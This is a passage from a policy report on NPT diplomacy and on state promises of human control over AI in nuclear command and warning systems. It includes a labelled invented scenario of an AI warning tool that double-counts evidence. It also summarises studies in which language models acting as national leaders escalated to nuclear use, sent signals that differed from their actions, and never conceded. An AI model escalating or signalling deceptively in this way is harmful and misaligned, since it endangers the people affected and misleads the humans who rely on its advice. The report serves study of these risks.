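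The three states distinguish between nuclear weapons that deter aggression and nuclear threats made for "military coercion, intimidation or blackmail". The distinction is reasonable, and Russia's threats during its invasion of Ukraine are a clear example of coercion. But deterrence also depends on a threat, so applying the distinction requires agreement about who the aggressor is. The three states also wrote the standard by which they judged themselves responsible. Some non-nuclear-weapon states object more fundamentally that calling any possessor responsible makes possession seem legitimate.

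### Four meanings of one word

*Nuclear responsibilities and the NPT* (Dee, 2025), a study published by BASIC, provides the most systematic evidence on how states use the word "responsible". Megan Dee, who teaches international politics at the University of Stirling, searched the statements, working papers and national reports of the 2025 Preparatory Committee for "responsible", "irresponsible", "responsibility" and "responsibilities". She found 330 uses and sorted them by a scheme that Alice Spilman and other BASIC researchers devised.

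In this scheme, responsibility can mean accountability for something a state has done, as when China accused the United States of evading "its responsibility for nuclear disarmament". It can mean an obligation, as it commonly does when non-nuclear-weapon states speak of the "special" responsibility of the five under Article VI. It can be an identity that a government claims. France called itself a "responsible nuclear weapon state" and even an "exemplary" one, while China preferred "responsible country". The word can also describe how a state does something, such as running a civil reactor programme. Croatia stretched this use when it said that NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, under which American nuclear weapons are based in allied countries, provide "responsible deterrence".

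All four meanings appear in the 2022 paper. The three states call themselves responsible custodians (identity) with a special responsibility (obligation), say they follow responsible practices (manner), and condemn Russia for irresponsible rhetoric (accountability). These meanings are easy to confuse. Handling nuclear weapons carefully is responsible behaviour, but it does not fulfil a government's obligation to negotiate their elimination.

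Non-nuclear-weapon states also take "responsible" to include duties that the three states' paper omits. Its list contains nothing about victims of nuclear testing. Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested nuclear weapons, wants the nuclear-weapon states to accept responsibility for the harm their tests caused. Other states, including China, spoke in 2025 of a duty to clean up contaminated land or compensate the affected countries.

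Dee traces the phrase "irresponsible rhetoric", applied to Russia's nuclear threats, to statements by France, the United Kingdom and the United States at the 2022 conference. By 2025 a growing number of non-nuclear-weapon states, especially NATO members, were using it, and the word "irresponsible" appeared 34 times at that year's meeting. The United Kingdom called Russia itself an "irresponsible nuclear weapons state".

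Dee thinks such exchanges encourage states to blame one another, and she proposes what she calls a nuclear responsibilities approach. Governments would discuss what each state's responsibilities are instead of arguing over who is responsible, which she regards as always subjective. They would begin by examining how they themselves use the word "responsible". A group of interested states would then compare views, and smaller groups would work on particular practices and report to all the parties. Finally, they would continue these discussions long enough for them to become a habit. Dee suggests starting with transparency, accountability and risk reduction. She considers the United Kingdom a natural leader, but wants a coalition that also includes non-nuclear-weapon states from different regions.

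The approach could help where states misunderstand one another, and Dee's examples show that they often do. It seems less promising where they understand one another and disagree. China told the 2025 meeting that the United States and Russia must make deep, legally binding cuts before others can join, while the United States wanted China to join talks immediately. Each government already knows what the other thinks China's responsibility is. Dee wrote the paper for a workshop hosted by the British Foreign Office, and the British government would presumably find it easier to discuss responsibilities in general than a date for disarmament.

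### The same argument in 2026

In October 2025 France delivered the three states' joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. They said they were committed to their Article VI obligations and wanted the coming Review Conference to succeed. Their joint statement of 21 May 2026 backed the American proposal for talks on strategic stability. In 2022 they had mainly described their own conduct, but by May 2026 they were also asking China and Russia to accept a particular negotiation.

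In its national statement, the United States promised to demonstrate its "continued commitment to responsible behavior as a nuclear-weapon State". It asked every delegation to press China and Russia to join talks "without further delay". France made its support for the talks conditional on an equitable basis, because its arsenal and Britain's are far smaller than the largest ones. France also announced that, as chair of the P5 process from the summer, it would support measures to reduce strategic risks, a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons and the test ban treaty's entry into force, all of which were in the 2022 paper.

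On 30 April the EU welcomed the promise of human control as "recent progress" and called on Russia and other nuclear-armed states to follow suit, although the three states had presented it as long-standing policy. The EU may have considered it progress that the three had put the policy in writing together, because other states could then ask Russia to make the same commitment.

China argued instead that the states with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility, which, taken literally, applies to Russia as much as to the United States. At the 2025 meeting China asked both to resume carrying out New START, but its sharpest criticism was of American spending on nuclear weapons. Its argument also allows China to expand its own arsenal in the meantime, and at the close of the 2026 conference the EU complained about an "opaque nuclear build-up".

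Russia usually answered charges of irresponsibility with charges of its own. In 2025, when France told it to live up to the responsibilities of a nuclear-weapon state, Russia replied that France bore responsibility for looting and violence in Ukraine. At the end of the 2026 conference, the Russian delegate presented his country as a defender of the treaty and complained that many delegations had come only to settle "political scores", according to the United Nations. He also called the unadopted final draft a serious and well-balanced compromise. Rauf finds this ironic, since Russia had spent the conference weakening language agreed at earlier meetings.

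The American closing statement also fits poorly with the 2022 paper. Rauf quotes the delegate as saying, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty." But the treaty includes Article VI, on disarmament, and the United States had accepted in 2022 that it had a special responsibility to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons. Canada, a NATO ally, asked the nuclear-weapon states to "honour their word".

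### A proposal to question the five in person

Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland proposed a way for other parties to ask questions about each nuclear-weapon state's description of its own conduct. The idea dates from around 1995, when the treaty was extended indefinitely and states discussed strengthening the review process under the slogan "permanence with accountability" (BASIC, 2026). Once the treaty could no longer expire, the non-nuclear-weapon states needed another way to hold the five nuclear-weapon states to their promises.

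Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland submitted an earlier version, *Transparency and improved monitoring of the implementation of article VI* (2023), in June 2023. That summer a working group on the review process failed to agree on recommendations, mainly because its members disagreed about transparency and accountability, according to VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna. In May 2025 Ireland spoke on the subject for 58 states in its *Joint Statement on behalf of a Group of States* (2025). They included Germany, Japan and Türkiye, which rely on American nuclear protection, as well as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states. Reaching Critical Will reports that the Preparatory Committee then ended without adopting its chair's draft decision on strengthening the review process.

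The proposal for the 2026 conference was working paper NPT/CONF.2026/WP.7, dated 4 March in the UN disarmament office's list (UNODA, 2026). Its sponsors, New Zealand, Ireland and Switzerland, explained it to Main Committee I in a joint speech, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026). They pointed out that the five nuclear-weapon states already submit national reports, but that no meeting systematically examines, compares or discusses them. They wanted the reports to concentrate more consistently on Article VI and related commitments, and each state to discuss its report in person with all the other parties once per review cycle.

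The sponsors tried to make their proposal easy to accept. They said it would create no new legal obligations and would not require any state to disclose anything it did not want to. Non-nuclear-weapon states could report too. The discussion could take place in Main Committee I or separately, and the conference could establish it in its final document or through a standalone decision. The sponsors added that transparency was no substitute for disarmament.

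A state could therefore have asked the United States what it means by human control, or asked China why it is building new missile silos. Either government could have declined to answer, so the procedure would not have verified anything. But refusing to answer in front of the other parties is politically damaging in a way that leaving the subject out of a written report is not. The parties could also have compared the answers from one review cycle to the next.

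The proposal had support beyond its sponsors. The EU submitted its own paper on the subject. In a paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative asked for better reporting and for discussion of the reports. France told the conference on 1 May that it favoured more transparency within the review cycle so that parties could better monitor commitments under all three pillars. Sahil Shah, in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, had urged Britain to use its P5 chairmanship to look for common ground on these requests. According to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026), however, the P5 as a group had been reluctant to accept such a procedure.

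### From plenary to "private plenary"

The proposal did well in the conference president's drafts until the last night. Under Rev.3, which he circulated on 21 May, the parties would "decide" to hold structured, interactive discussions in plenary, with one session at each Review Conference for each of the five nuclear-weapon states. The UN disarmament office would collect questions from the parties and circulate them in advance. Elbahtimy called this the most concrete and action-oriented part of the draft. The non-nuclear-weapon states also stood to gain most from it, since the draft had weakened the language on risk reduction and dropped the language on human control.

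Around midnight the president issued his last text, which the UN calls Rev.4 and some observers call CRP.4. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, compares the two versions. The five would now present their reports only in "the next review cycle", which made the procedure a single trial. The new text also dropped the requirement for "interactive discussion" and moved the sessions to a "private plenary". The draft left that term vague, but Elbahtimy thinks it probably meant excluding international organisations, regional bodies and civil society.

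Rauf also reports that the sessions were changed from open to private, which he says gutted the transparency mechanism "of actual transparency". The complaint is fair to researchers and campaigners, who would have lost the chance to hear the answers. But a private plenary would presumably still have been open to every party, and the three sponsors had asked in their speech for a dialogue among all parties without insisting that the public could watch. Losing the word "interactive" was probably worse for them, because a nuclear-weapon state might then have read out its report and left. According to Elbahtimy, many non-nuclear-weapon states blamed the changes on heavy lobbying by the nuclear-armed states, but he does not say which of the five asked for which change.

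The president never put Rev.4 to the conference for adoption because the United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's nuclear programme. At the closing meeting, the American delegate proposed adopting paragraphs 37 to 43 of the failed draft, on the review process, as a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal, and the sponsors of WP.7 had said weeks earlier that they could accept a standalone decision.

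Russia and China opposed the American proposal to keep one section of the text after the rest of the bargain had collapsed. The Russian delegate objected to removing provisions, and the Chinese delegate said that the conference could not adopt "part of the package". There is a case for that view, since delegations had accepted losses in some sections in return for gains in others. Russia and China also had a reason to object regardless of the procedure, because they would have been among the five states facing questions. The American offer was not especially generous, since by then the paragraphs required little of any nuclear-weapon state.

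The president concluded that there was no consensus, and the proposal was not adopted. The five can keep submitting national reports, but no meeting is required to examine them. According to the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), a transcript of the final morning, the next Preparatory Committee will open in Vienna on 10 July 2028.

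## What the promises of human control cover

All five nuclear-weapon states have now promised in writing some human control over nuclear weapons, but their promises cover different parts of the process leading to a launch. China has agreed with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have also promised human involvement in the actions that inform that decision, which is where most of the likely uses of AI are. The Arms Control Association calls this a "broad but loose consensus". According to Su and colleagues, governments have not yet fully explained which actions must stay in human hands.

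### What each government wrote

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, recommended that key states affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The P5 states have since used at least eight wordings for promises of human control, several of which cover more than the decision to use nuclear weapons, the only subject of the commission's recommendation.

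| Text | Main words | What they reach |
|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons", whatever the use of AI | The weapons |
| Working paper of France, the United Kingdom and the United States, July 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Information, decision and execution |
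| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions | Information, decision and execution |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise the rule of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
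| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | Weapons systems, nuclear or not |
| Russian national report, 2026 | "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" for human involvement and judgment | The whole field, without detail |
| US national report, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Information, decision and execution |

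The 2022 working paper contains the most demanding promise because it covers both what happens before a leader decides ("informing") and what happens after ("executing"). But the promise applies only to "critical" actions, which France, the United Kingdom and the United States did not define. They also promised both "control" and "involvement" without distinguishing the two, although an officer who watches a screen is involved in a warning but may have no control over it.

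The American wording became looser between 2022 and 2026. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or executing the president's decision. The Trump administration's 2026 national report keeps a human in the loop "in all cases" but no longer mentions every critical action, so a single officer somewhere between the sensors and the president might be enough. The Arms Control Association treats the 2026 sentence as a reaffirmation of existing policy, and the change may be mere abbreviation. Still, the newer wording would leave more room for an official who wanted to automate more steps.

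In section 1638, Congress protected the principle that a launch requires a "positive" human action, meaning something a person has to do before the launch can go ahead. A supervisor's failure to object would not count. According to the sentence the Arms Control Association quotes, AI "should not" compromise this principle, which is a statement of policy and not a criminal prohibition.

China was reluctant to promise human control. In September 2024, 60 of the roughly 100 countries at a summit in Seoul on military AI adopted a "blueprint for action" that repeats the three states' 2022 wording. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, China did not sign, and the White House had earlier disclosed that Beijing refused to limit nuclear decisions to humans. Two months later, Xi accepted that principle at a meeting with Biden in Lima. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered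 nukes* presents this as a victory for Biden, since China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. This suggests that Beijing found a rule about the decision easier to accept than a rule about everything that informs it. But the blueprint covered much else, and China may have had other reasons not to sign.

The Chinese white paper of November 2025 adds that human beings must bear ultimate responsibility. This requirement applies to "relevant weapons systems", and an early-warning satellite is not obviously one. The scope matters in practice because China is improving its early warning, command and control, and rapid response, according to the excerpts reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

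Russia's promise is the newest of the five. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter article on the Russian national report, calls the passage encouraging and reports no known earlier Russian statement like it. The passage refers to "technological progress" but does not name AI. The newsletter's version promises strict "control" by the top military and political leadership, while the Arms Control Association's machine translation promises strict "oversight". Oversight sounds more like a human on the loop, but both versions may be translating the Russian word *kontrol*, which can mean either.

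France has added little of its own. Its latest national report, which dates from 2025 according to Strategic Simplicity, notes the 2022 promise under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. France's strategic review of July 2025 makes the president solely responsible for that decision, but this does not settle how much of the president's information may come from a machine.

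Some non-nuclear-weapon states dislike even the strongest version. The United States included the 2022 sentence in its first draft of a political declaration on military AI in 2023, then removed it when seeking other countries' support. Su and colleagues report that officials from non-nuclear-weapon states questioned the principle in closed meetings, saying that an emphasis on human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

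### Russia's objection to "meaningful human control"

In December 2024 Russia sent the United Nations its views on military AI. It called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the use of force. But it opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define it. It made the same objection to "forms and degree of human involvement", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and technical terms including "traceability" and "explainability".

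Campaigners and some governments use the word "meaningful" to rule out control in which a person merely presses a button when a machine prompts them. A 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons suggests what they want instead. As Su and colleagues summarise it, states think operators need enough information about the system and the situation, and must be able to exercise judgment, restrict the system's tasks, change its mission and switch it off. These discussions concerned conventional weapons, and nobody has agreed to apply the requirements to nuclear ones.

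Russia is right that the term it rejects has no settled meaning, but its own phrase, "a decisive role", is no better defined. The US Defense Department is also cautious about the word "control". For conventional weapons, it asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment", partly because nobody can steer a missile continuously from launch to impact. Governments usually deal with an undefined term by negotiating a definition, but Russia has also argued that talks on rules for AI are premature because states lack a common understanding. That position leaves states no obvious way to reach one.

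The objection to "explainability" and "traceability" may matter more than the objection to "meaningful". A state that accepts human control but rejects these two properties agrees that a person will decide, but not that the person should be able to find out why a machine raised an alarm.

Russian commanders do not seem eager to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Sergei Karakaev, who leads the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in that decision was "currently impractical". He explained that even the AI his forces were introducing for some routine operations had not been fully studied, and that weapons of such power need "constant human attention". The word "currently" allows for a different view once the technology has improved.

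### An invented alarm

The following example and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a state has made every promise in the table and is in a tense crisis with a nuclear-armed adversary. An AI tool combines the state's satellite and radar data and intelligence reports into a single estimate of the probability that the state is under attack.

Before the alarm, the tool puts the probability of attack at 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99. An infrared satellite then detects heat that is 20 times as likely to appear during an attack as at other times. The tool also receives reports of unusual radio traffic at the adversary's missile bases, which it rates as 10 times as likely during an attack. It multiplies the odds by 20 and then by 10, which gives 200 to 99. Two minutes after the satellite's first detection, it displays a 67 per cent probability of attack.

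The calculation is correct only if the heat and the radio traffic are independent pieces of evidence. Here the adversary is testing a missile, and a test produces both. Once the tool has counted the heat, the radio traffic should add almost nothing, so the odds should stay at about 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 per cent. An officer who sees only the final figure cannot tell that the tool has in effect counted the same evidence twice.

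The duty officers have two minutes to review the figure, and they confirm it. The tool then ranks several options for retaliation. The leader receives the briefing seven minutes after the first detection and has six minutes to decide. If the leader orders a launch, crews check that the order is genuine and carry it out.

| Step | 2022 working paper and posture review | US report, 2026 | Section 1638 | Biden–Xi | China, 2025 | Russia, 2026 |
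|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite software detects heat | Broken, read literally | Unclear | Silent | Silent | Silent | Unclear |
| AI tool reports 67 per cent | Broken, read literally | Unclear | Silent | Silent | Silent | Unclear |
| Officers confirm the figure | Involvement met, control doubtful | Met | Silent | Silent | Silent | Unclear |
| AI tool ranks the options | Broken if nobody can change the list | Unclear | Silent | Silent | Silent | Unclear |
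| Leader decides | Met | Met | Silent | Met | Met | Met |
| Crews carry out the order | Met | Met | Met | Silent | Met | Met |

These verdicts are interpretations of the texts, and a government might defend others. The first row shows why the sponsors of the 2022 promise cannot have meant it literally. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) points out that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. If every critical action needed a person, the three states would have broken the promise on the day they made it. They presumably meant that people supervise the automated steps. But on that looser reading the 67 per cent figure also complies, since the duty officers saw and approved it.

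The officers were not careless, but they had two minutes, a single number and no view of the calculation behind it. They lacked the information that control requires by the standards in the UN report on autonomous weapons, even though a human was in the loop by the standards of the 2026 American report.

The ranking of options raises a similar problem. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warned in a speech to Nobel laureates that leaders with little time could receive a menu of possible strikes drawn up by algorithms (Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). If the tool left out the option of waiting for more evidence, the leader could still ask for it but might not think to do so in six minutes.

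A decision by the leader satisfies nearly every promise of human control. Another commitment in the 2022 working paper may be an exception. The three states said they would allow leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action", but they did not specify how long that is, so it is impossible to tell whether six minutes is enough.

The last row matters if the state automates the launch itself. If the leader gives the order and software then authenticates it and fires the missiles without any crew, this would break the 2022 promise and violate the policy in section 1638. It would be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement, because a human made the decision.

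A leader could also decide in advance, by ordering an automatic launch whenever the tool reports a probability above 95 per cent. That order would, in a sense, be a human decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi surely did not mean to permit it, but their sentence does not specify when the human has to decide.

One existing safeguard might catch the error. According to Su and colleagues, the United States relies on data from several independent sensors for its option to launch on warning. A ground radar that detected no incoming missiles would contradict the satellite. This safeguard works best if officers see the two results separately. A tool that merges them into one probability may save time but hide a disagreement that should make officers hesitate.

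### Whether a person in the chain is enough

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, observes that people who want a human in the loop usually have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, who recognized the false alarm of 1983. Keating finds this too comforting and points to a CNN report of September 2026 about false intelligence from AI in the US military during the war with Iran. That case did not concern nuclear warning, but it is closer to current technology than Petrov's computer.

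Researchers call excessive trust in machine advice "automation bias". Su and colleagues describe how it could develop as operators stop questioning a system's output and come to mistake its suggestions for their own judgment. A tool that is usually right would encourage this, because officers might see it perform well in hundreds of exercises and never encounter the rare situation in which it fails.

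Some of the best experimental evidence comes from Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. This gives some support to the idea that training helps. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for a wrong answer, so the experiment cannot show how a trained officer would behave during a nuclear alarm.

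Other researchers have put language models in the leader's place. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), which Su and colleagues cite, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in a simulated world of eight countries. In each simulation, copies of the same model ran all eight countries and chose among actions from diplomacy to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

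In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London found much more frequent nuclear use. He had three newer models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and chose both a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose to give in. The OpenAI model was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is worrying if leaders would seek advice from such a model with only minutes to decide.

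Twenty-one games among three models is a small sample, and the results may depend on the scenarios and prompts. A model may also treat a war game as a story or a contest to be won. More importantly, the models made decisions that every promise in the table reserves for humans, so the simulations can suggest what advice a leader might receive, but not whether the leader would follow it. The aircraft experiment tested whether people follow advice, but not in a nuclear crisis. None of the three studies tested experienced officers who have minutes to judge a machine's estimate of a nuclear attack, as in the invented alarm.

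A human in the chain can still be useful, because a person can ask whether an attack makes political sense, telephone a colleague or wait. But the promises do not ensure that the person will have the time, information or authority to do so.

### What governments have installed and why they want it

There is little public information about actual systems. Su and colleagues found in October 2025 that many nuclear-armed states had explored AI for early warning, but that nobody had yet directly linked AI to their efforts to be able to launch on warning. They also reported that no autonomous nuclear weapon system is thought to be in operation. Russia's Poseidon, an underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead, worries analysts most.

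In February 2026 Lora Saalman of SIPRI surveyed what China, India and the United States have integrated into their nuclear systems. According to the summary of her findings in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026), China and India have released little official information about their nuclear command systems, while the United States has historically published a great deal. Such a survey can easily make the most open government look the most reckless, and the lack of published evidence about China is only weak evidence that China has installed nothing.

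American sources do report that AI is entering nuclear operations. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which operates the country's nuclear forces, as telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help it analyse vast streams of data. The commander did not say in that sentence whether the data include missile warnings. In September the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* treated the integration of AI into nuclear systems as already under way and found the safeguards missing.

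Critics sometimes understate the military case for these tools. In October 2024 the previous head of Strategic Command argued that advanced AI and data analysis would provide "decision advantage" and strengthen deterrence. Agahi thinks advances in AI could improve how systems process, verify and present information. In the invented alarm, a better tool might have recognised the signs of a missile test and reported 17 per cent, where tired officers working from separate screens might have assumed an attack.

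The argument is especially attractive to a state with too little time for a committee to deliberate. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, an Indian missile struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use more AI, though the episode could equally lead both governments to keep such missiles away from command centres.

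The five nuclear-weapon states generally have more time to respond, since their missiles would cross greater distances. But a retired Chinese colonel, Yang Chengjun, claimed in 2020 that China could respond within minutes and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. A state with that ambition has a reason to speed up every step before the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Biden–Xi statement does not limit those steps.

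### The problem of checking

Foreign governments can count missile silos from space, but a state could install new warning software overnight without changing anything visible to a satellite. Even an inspector with access to the computers would learn only part of what matters, because a tool can meet every technical requirement while the officers who use it gradually stop questioning it. A government might therefore break its promise of human control without noticing.

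AI gives governments another reason for secrecy, because an adversary who learned how a warning tool weighs evidence could use that knowledge to deceive it. When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in nuclear command in 2025, the British Ministry of Defence replied only that it was researching how to identify and reduce the risks of AI in sensitive applications, and Russia and China can expect to be told even less.

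Russia and China reject the idea that more openness is always better. In its 2026 national report, Russia says that it "does not view transparency in terms of absolute values" and that a badly designed policy could increase strategic risks. In its white paper, China treats transparency as voluntary and considers openness about intentions the most useful kind at present. Western states are not all becoming more open either, since France announced in March 2026 that it would stop publishing figures on its arsenal.

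Kimball proposes rules that would be easier to check than a general promise. AI that assists early warning would stay physically disconnected from launch systems, and states would not use AI to select nuclear targets. Inspectors could in principle confirm a physical gap more easily than judge an algorithm, though they would need access to some of a state's most secret sites. Physical separation would also not address the invented alarm, because a person passed the 67 per cent figure to the launch system. Kimball therefore also wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools they use and how they limit the risks.

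Su and colleagues suggest starting with a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which states could accept relatively easily if none of them has such a system yet. They point out that the ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle able to carry either a nuclear or a conventional weapon, because states could otherwise evade it by calling their systems conventional. This broader ban would be easier to verify but much harder to negotiate.

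A government can also check itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a "fail-safe review" of how its own nuclear systems, including any AI in them, could go wrong. The United States conducted one in 2022. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to deny federal money for any autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon, and auditors could have traced the spending. Such checks might find the error in the invented alarm before it happened, but they would not reassure an adversary, who would have to trust the reviewers.

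Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) offers a way for rivals to begin discussing AI risks without revealing their own secrets. One government would describe how it interprets the risks of a rival's AI system, and the rival could comment or correct it. The reply might be false, but the government giving it would at least learn which of its systems the other fears.

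The main obstacle in mid-2026 was that the major nuclear-armed states, as the Arms Control Association reported in July, had no active talks on how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice or enforce it. In November the association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argued that security agreements must turn the principle into operational safeguards. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen later that month, they promised closer cooperation on AI but set no date or format for their planned talks on nuclear risks, according to *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026). The summary of their declaration in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) includes the familiar sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won but no pledge of human control.

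## What non-nuclear states have proposed on AI and emerging technology

Non-nuclear-weapon states have no nuclear command systems, so they can only ask other states to act on AI in those systems. In the NPT review process, they first asked for talks on "emerging technologies", a term that includes AI, cyber tools and anti-satellite weapons. By 2025, several of them wanted specific promises about AI. Some also want AI to support the treaty by helping inspectors look for secret nuclear work. This idea is less controversial, and it could either lead states to discuss AI in command systems or let them avoid the subject.

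### A promise of talks in 2022

The 2022 Review Conference nearly adopted a draft (NPT/CONF.2020/WP.77) that would have committed the five nuclear-weapon states "to intensify regular dialogue" with one another and with the non-nuclear-weapon states. The dialogue would have covered nuclear doctrines and arsenals, the causes of international tension and, listed last, "the potential implications of emerging technologies". The draft also called on the five to report on these commitments at later meetings.

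The clause did not name AI or command systems, and a national security reservation earlier in the same item would have let each of the five nuclear-weapon states decide how much to discuss. But the clause would have included the non-nuclear-weapon states in the discussion, which the P5 process does not. The same item committed the five to procedures that give leaders more time to decide, which would help with a false alarm from any source.

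Russia blocked the draft over language on another subject. In 2025 the Stockholm Initiative wrote that "a call was made" at the 2022 conference for this dialogue, but did not mention that the conference never adopted the call.

### Little progress in 2023 and 2024

At the start of the next review cycle, no paper in Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2023 NPT Preparatory Committee* had AI or emerging technologies in its title. Delegates may have raised the subject in speeches, but after Iran objected, the session's papers did not include a chair's summary to record them.

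The United States tried to bring AI into the P5 process in March 2023, according to *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (Alvira, 2025), so it was more active on the subject that year than the five states' communiqués suggest. Sanaa Alvira, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in New Delhi, quotes an American warning that "irresponsible" use of AI to inform or support nuclear operations could affect nuclear risks. She does not report how the other four states responded.

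In his summary of the 2024 session of the NPT Preparatory Committee, the chair wrote that some states wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to keep working on the risks from AI and offensive cyber capabilities. Some states argued more radically to the committee that discussions of nuclear deterrence needed a "paradigm shift", with more attention to its risks, including "the unknown impact of new and disruptive technologies". On this view, AI is a reason to doubt deterrence itself, even if the five manage AI's risks better.

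Neither point was prominent. The chair's own assessment of the treaty, *Towards 2026* (NPT Preparatory Committee, 2024), does not mention AI. Its main remark on technology is that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps developing its inspection methods. Delegations had more basic disagreements, and on the last day some complained that the revised summary gave undue emphasis to positions that undermine disarmament, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom's *NPT News in Review* (2026).

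### Speeches and a draft paragraph in 2025

AI came up more often at the third session, which opened in New York on 28 April 2025. Alvira quotes several delegations, whose requests differed. Thailand and Costa Rica asked for attention to emerging technologies more than for any particular measure. Thailand said that the convergence of AI, cyber and space technologies with nuclear command and delivery systems had made the dangers more complex and less predictable. It wanted states to use foresight and agree on "a coordinated, comprehensive strategy". Costa Rica wanted non-proliferation governance to cover these technologies as a matter of urgency.

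Brazil warned that AI in nuclear command, other forms of autonomy and weapons in space could be destabilising and could "fuel further qualitative and quantitative expansions of existing arsenals". For example, a government that expects an adversary's AI to find its mobile missiles might build more of them. If Brazil is right, AI falls under Article VI, which covers the nuclear arms race as well as disarmament. Rules to prevent accidental launches would then address only part of the problem.

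The African Group came closest to outright opposition, expressing deep concern about "any attempt" to use AI in managing nuclear weapons. Until states eliminate those weapons, it wanted "full and meaningful human control" over them and their delivery systems. South Korea preferred the 2022 wording of France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which covers all actions critical to informing and executing a decision. It asked the Review Conference to call on all five nuclear-weapon states to endorse that wording and carry it out.

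Kazakhstan co-sponsored the Stockholm Initiative's paper on emerging technologies. It also co-sponsored *Reducing the risk of nuclear conflict* with Brazil, Thailand, France, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The chair circulated draft recommendations on 5 May and a revision on 8 May, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee*. China objected that the phrase "meaningful human control" over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems was poorly defined and had no international definition. Russia had made the same complaint to the United Nations five months earlier. El Salvador and others wanted the text to cover the benefits of new technology as well as its risks.

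Under the revised paragraph, the five nuclear-weapon states would have to renew their promise of "human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons". The revision dropped the word "meaningful", presumably to satisfy China, and applied control to decisions rather than to the weapons themselves. The new wording was close to what Xi had accepted from Biden six months before. States were also asked to be more aware of risks and opportunities and to discuss how emerging technologies could benefit disarmament.

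The text ended with a reference to the need for an international legal regime on emerging technologies. This went further than any request by the Stockholm Initiative, whose members wanted political commitments. But the text only called for states to take the need "into account" and did not propose negotiations.

The parties did not agree on the recommendations. The chair sent them to the 2026 conference on his own initiative as a working paper, the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Recommandations formulées par la présidence de la troisième session du Comité préparatoire* (2025). He kept the paragraph on human control and a statement that risk reduction cannot replace disarmament. He noted that the recommendations did not represent any delegation's final position. The General Assembly addressed AI in nuclear command in a separate resolution later in 2025.

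### The Stockholm Initiative's paper

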